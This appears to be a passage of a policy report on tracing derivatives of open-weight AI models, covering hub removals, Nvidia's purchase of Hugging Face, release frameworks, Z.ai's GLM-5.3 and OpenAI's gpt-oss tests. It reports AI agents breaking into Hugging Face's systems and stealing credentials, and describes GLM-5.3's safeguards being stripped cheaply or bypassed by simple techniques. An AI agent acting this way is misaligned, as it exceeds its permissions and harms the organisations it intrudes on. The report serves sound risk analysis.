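If Hugging Face judges models mainly by their advertised purpose, uploaders can easily get around the rule. Audnai's removed model and its remaining GLM-5.3 derivative have almost the same name, except for the words about offensive cyber. Public listings do not show whether the two models have the same weights, but Hugging Face could check by comparing file hashes. If models are removed for their labels, uploaders may also drop the labels that researchers search for. A policy based on tests of what a model does would avoid this, but it would cost much more to run.

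### Moving to another host

Strict rules on one hub can push models to another. In May 2025, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment processors. It gave the original uploaders what it called "a short period of time" before the models disappeared. According to 404 Media, users had already started organising on the chat service Discord to save them, and the effort sped up after the announcement. Through this effort, thousands of the models reached Hugging Face.

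The notice period was fair to uploaders with harmless models, but it also gave everyone else time to make copies. A hub planning a removal on this scale could first record the file hashes and share them with other hubs, which could then recognise exact copies. Altered files would no longer match, but many people who save thousands of models in batches will not bother to alter them.

Removing a model from a platform still reduces its reach, even if it moves to an obscure site or a file-sharing network. The inexperienced users who depend on search and clear labels are the most likely to give up looking for it. But the move also makes tracing harder, because the new host may have no field for naming the parent model, and the old page is gone, along with its model card and links to derivatives.

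### One company's registry

So much tracing depends on Hugging Face that its ownership matters. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million. Estrada (2026) concludes in Fortune that Nvidia is paying mainly for a strategic position at the centre of open-source AI. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the deal as an attempt by Nvidia to increase its control over the software that AI developers use.

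In its statement, Nvidia promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia also mentions improvements to safety and model evaluation, but makes no commitment there about lineage records, removals or researchers' access to the hub's data. Those are the commitments that matter for tracing, because almost every large study of reuse depends on metadata that Hugging Face chooses to make public.

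The purchase could help, because checking the parent of every upload takes computing power and engineers, and Nvidia has plenty of both. But Nvidia also has a conflict of interest. It says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models, so it would be setting the rules for its competitors' models as well as its own. It could also gain access to internal download records that show which of those models are becoming popular.

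Relying on one registry is risky, no matter who owns it. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). If the intruder had changed parent fields or replaced model files, users would have needed an independent record to detect the changes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes new credentials, stricter controls and faster alerts, all of which protect the registry itself.

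A copy of the records held by another organization would protect against intruders and changes of policy. Research groups have saved snapshots of the hub's metadata for their studies, but these go out of date within weeks. A university or public archive could keep a continuously updated copy of parent links and file hashes without storing any weights. At an assumed one kilobyte per model, the links and hashes for 3.2 million models would take up about 3.2 gigabytes, less than many single models on the hub.

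## Would better tracing change release decisions?

Better tracing would improve most decisions after a release, such as whom to warn about a flaw. It would help less with the decision to publish the weights, because a developer makes that choice before the model has any derivatives to trace. The only records available then describe older models, and a new model can be much more dangerous than its predecessor.

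### Five decisions

| Decision | Forward tracing (finding what others made from a component) | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Warning users of a flaw | Essential | Not needed |
| Removing derivatives | Essential for finding copies | Not needed if tests show what the model does |
| Enforcing a licence | Needed to find the derivative | Needed if the licence bans particular uses |
| Choosing safeguards for the next model | Useful, to see how people altered the last one | Useful |
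| Withholding weights | Of limited use | Needed to estimate how many people would misuse the model |

Better tracing would help most with warnings. To send one, the freelancer who made Heron-Letters needs to reach the hobbyist and Quill's maker, but she doesn't need to know what Quill's customers write. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to many applications at once, and that a fix works only where other developers choose to install it. Because the model can't be recalled, the best substitute is a list of the people who have it.

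Removing derivatives requires forward tracing to find them and testing to learn what they do. Better records will not help much, though, if a hub leaves up models whose names already reveal their parent and purpose, as Hugging Face did after it removed one hacking model in October.

Proof that one model was built from another may be enough to enforce a licence's requirement to credit the original developer, but enforcing a ban on certain uses requires evidence of those uses. Some developers have few such terms to enforce. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the permissive MIT licence with "no regional limits", according to SemiAnalysis. Lineage records are also of limited use in tracing what GLM-5.2 itself was built from. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a suggestion by researchers at the security company Graphistry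 that Z.ai had distilled it from two American closed models. To prove that, the American companies would need records of Z.ai's queries, which model trees do not contain.

Tracing could influence the next release most directly by helping developers choose safeguards. Suppose Heron Labs finds 400 safety-modified derivatives of Heron-8B, and 350 of them were made with the same free tool. The company can run that tool on its next model before publishing it. If the first modified version of Heron-8B appeared after three days, the company also knows that more refusal training of the same kind would do little to delay modified versions of the next model.

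Developers who learn that a safeguard fails still need a better one. One alternative is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues review evidence that filtering lasts better for whole fields of science, such as knowledge relevant to biological threats, than for simple tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. Researchers don't yet know whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also weakening defensive security work.

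Whether to withhold weights depends mostly on what a modified version could do, which the developer has to test. Withholding them also may not keep a capability out of circulation for long. In July, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. If Heron Labs waited a year for better data on its last model, a competitor might publish the same capability in the meantime.

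### What hidden derivatives do to an estimate

Suppose Heron Labs wants to know what share of Heron-8B's derivatives are harmful. The hub shows 10,000 derivatives, and tests find that 300 of them are harmful. Another 5,000 are hidden, because their makers left the parent field blank or never published them. If *h* of the hidden models are harmful, then:

harmful share = (300 + *h*) ÷ 15,000

Since *h* could be anything from 0 to 5,000, the share is between 2% and about 35%. The 3% found among the visible derivatives is a poor guide to the rest, because people with something to hide are more likely to keep their derivatives out of view.

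Now suppose tests of model weights uncover 2,000 of the hidden derivatives, and 200 of these are harmful. Heron Labs then knows of 500 harmful models, and 3,000 derivatives are still hidden. The harmful share is now between 3.3% (500 ÷ 15,000) and 23.3% (3,500 ÷ 15,000). The range has shrunk from 33 percentage points to 20, and it would have shrunk by the same amount however many of the 2,000 were harmful, because its width depends only on how many derivatives are still hidden.

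Testing a random sample would give a much narrower range for the overall harmful share, with a twentieth of the work. If testers could pick 100 of the original 5,000 hidden models at random and found 10 harmful ones, the harmful share of all 5,000 would probably be between about 5% and 18%. That would put the overall share between 3.7% and 8%.

A hub could draw such a sample from its own uploads by testing models with no declared parent, but nobody can sample the models on private computers. The figure of 5,000 would be a guess. If there were 20,000 hidden derivatives instead, the original upper limit would be 68%.

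Even an exact share would not measure the harm done. Suppose Heron Labs learned that 5% of the derivatives, or 750 models, were harmful. Criminals might use all 750 every day, or 749 might sit unused while a gang uses the last one to defraud thousands of people. The share would also leave out harm from ordinary models. The attackers behind the LAMEHUG malware used an unmodified coding model, which would count as harmless. To estimate harm, the company would need to know how often people misused each model and how much damage followed.

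### A framework for deciding without full visibility

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published their framework in 2026. It covers open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the best available, and it starts from the assumption that developers cannot monitor what happens after release. It asks them to judge four dimensions together:

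- The deployment environment is where people run the model and what oversight exists there.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from an ordinary user with a published jailbreak to a team with resources like the developer's.
- The enabling capability is what a skilled team could get out of the model after modifying it.
- Societal resilience is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

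A release crosses the risk threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The framework calls for an overall judgement and gives no formula.

It argues that the same capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a model for a certain attack, and society can cope with at most ten successes. If the company hosting the model blocks 900 of them, the other 100 can succeed up to 10% of the time without exceeding that limit. If anyone can download the weights, nobody is blocked, and a 1% success rate is enough to reach the limit.

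How much lower the threshold should be depends on how well hosting companies stop misuse. According to the framework, users can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards through the company's own fine-tuning service. If the host in the example blocked only 500 people, the hosted model's limit would be 2%, much closer to the 1% for open weights. The framework does not include an estimate of the difference, but hosting companies could help by publishing how much misuse they stop.

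The final judgement puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if people modify the model to remove its safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. If a model moves into the red zone after its weights are public, hubs, hosting companies and defenders have to respond.

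Tracing would be most useful for judging the environment and the threat source. One concern in the framework is that one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for users who couldn't have removed them themselves. A hub's records can show how quickly that happened with earlier models.

In place of direct monitoring, the framework suggests that developers look at abuse of similar hosted models, monitor derivatives on public sites, and share early warnings and incident reports. It states that these indirect signals do not fully replace direct monitoring. Abuse of hosted models may be a poor guide to private use, because the people most worried about a ban have the best reason to run a model themselves. Monitoring public sites misses hidden derivatives, and incident reports depend on someone identifying the model. The framework also does not specify how many derivatives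 or incidents should move a model from one zone to another, so two developers could see the same signals and reach different decisions.

### GLM-5.3

The framework presents Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the time to test the model and strengthen its controls, while selected security partners had access in controlled environments.

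Accounts of the next step differ. According to the framework, broader access and an online service followed the partners' evaluation, and the weights came last. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists prices for subscriptions and the online service while the weights were still due. Paying customers therefore had access before the weights came out, and it is unclear how long the security partners were the only ones with access.

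The weights for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were due around 28 August. By 6 September, Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, and the hub listed 37 quantized versions and three fine-tunes. By the end of September, versions without safeguards were circulating online, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), a machine-written news summary. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200.

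On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The researchers concluded that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

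Vonk reports that GLM-5.3's 12% success rate against known browser flaws came from 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders, completed 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another test, one researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

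Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution was justified. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reached a similar view on 17 September, when it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.ai also wrote in its model card that the model's cyber skills developed "faster than we expected".

Z.ai attributed the delay to the model's capability, and the published accounts do not mention any data about derivatives of GLM-5.2. There would have been little such data anyway, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only two months earlier. The data could also have been misleading, because a record of how people had used GLM-5.2 could not have revealed how much better the newer model was at building attacks. The two models share the same base model, but further training alone raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks,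 from 24.4% to 54.4%.

Better tracing could still have improved the safeguards. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring. If Z.ai had known how quickly people removed GLM-5.2's refusals, it would have had good reason not to rely on the training either. It might then have given software companies more than two weeks to fix flaws before it published the weights. But Z.ai already accepted that it could not control what people did with the model, so more evidence that people modify models would probably not have persuaded it to keep the weights private.

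Evidence of use might have been more persuasive, and some of it may be easier to collect for GLM-5.3 than for small models. The model has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 1,500 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 380 at 4 bits. Few people can run that at home, so many users will rent servers or pay a hosting company that can keep logs. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash is also cheap to use through a hosting company. Le Fil IA reports that a reliable attack on the Chrome browser was put together with Flash for $20.40 at the prices of Z.ai's online service. Anyone who did this through the service would leave a record with Z.ai, but a well-funded group with its own servers would not.

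More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of an immediate wave. But investigations often take longer than a month, and Lambert's argument would be much stronger if investigators could usually tell which model an attacker had used.

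### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI made its 2025 decision about gpt-oss on a different basis, by testing how dangerous its researchers could make the model before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the results. For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment. They then compared the modified versions with other open and closed models.

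The modified gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

Testing a model after the kind of modification that others might attempt is a better basis for a release decision than counting earlier derivatives, because it measures the model in question. If the test shows that the model hardly improves anyone's chance of carrying out an attack, missing data on the number of attackers matters less, since the added risk is small whether 100 people or 10,000 try. The number of likely attackers matters far more for GLM-5.3, which gave people a large new capability, but tracing struggles to provide that number.

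OpenAI does not appear to have used tracing in its published reasoning. It had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, so it had no recent derivatives of its own to study. It could have studied derivatives of other companies' models to learn what people were modifying models to do. Sexual role-play and fraud, for example, are outside the two areas OpenAI tested. Better data might have led OpenAI to test for more kinds of harm, but it seems unlikely to have reversed the decision, since people could already download other capable models and modify them for the same purposes.

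The test results were also useful beyond the decision to release. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found that one way of filtering training data was ineffective for gpt-oss. A developer that learns this before release can try another safeguard. If it finds out only after release, from a hub's list of derivatives, it can only apply the lesson to its next model.

### Benefits that tracing misses

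A developer that counted only the harm it could trace would withhold too many models, because the benefits of open weights are often as hard to trace as the harms. The framework lists independent scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader distribution of power, and many of these benefits depend on people using a model without asking its developer. Vonk values having a model on his own laptop because nobody can take it away, raise its price or quietly change it. Someone who chooses a model for those reasons may never tell anyone they use it.

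The best-documented recent benefit of open models became public because of a break-in at Hugging Face. When AI agents from OpenAI got into its systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate after the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests, Axios reports. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* presents this as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that will answer them at once, but weaker evidence that everyone needs the weights, because a closed-model company could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance. However, a company that has just been breached may not want to send its records to an outside provider, and open weights allow it to keep them in-house.

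Some of the opposition to open models is also commercial. Lawfare reports a claim by a source close to the Trump administration that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months, and notes that capable open models undercut those labs' business. The labs' warnings may still be true, and Z.ai has commercial reasons to release its models too. Because both sides have commercial interests, the examples they choose aren't a reliable measure of how open models are used.

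Missing data makes estimates of benefit uncertain in the same way as estimates of harm. Suppose Heron Labs can confirm that 200 organisations do useful work with Heron-8B, and another 5,000 run it privately, so the number that benefit could be anywhere from 200 to 5,200. If the company uses the highest possible figure for hidden harm and the lowest for hidden benefit, it will decide against almost any release, while doing the reverse would justify almost any release.

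Security research could help measure some benefits of open weights without monitoring users. According to Axios, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. Z.ai could have found many of those flaws without publishing any weights. But fixes to open-source software are public, so maintainers could record which model found each flaw and whether they ran it themselves. Those records would show how much defenders gained from access to the weights, and Z.ai could use them when deciding how to release its next model.
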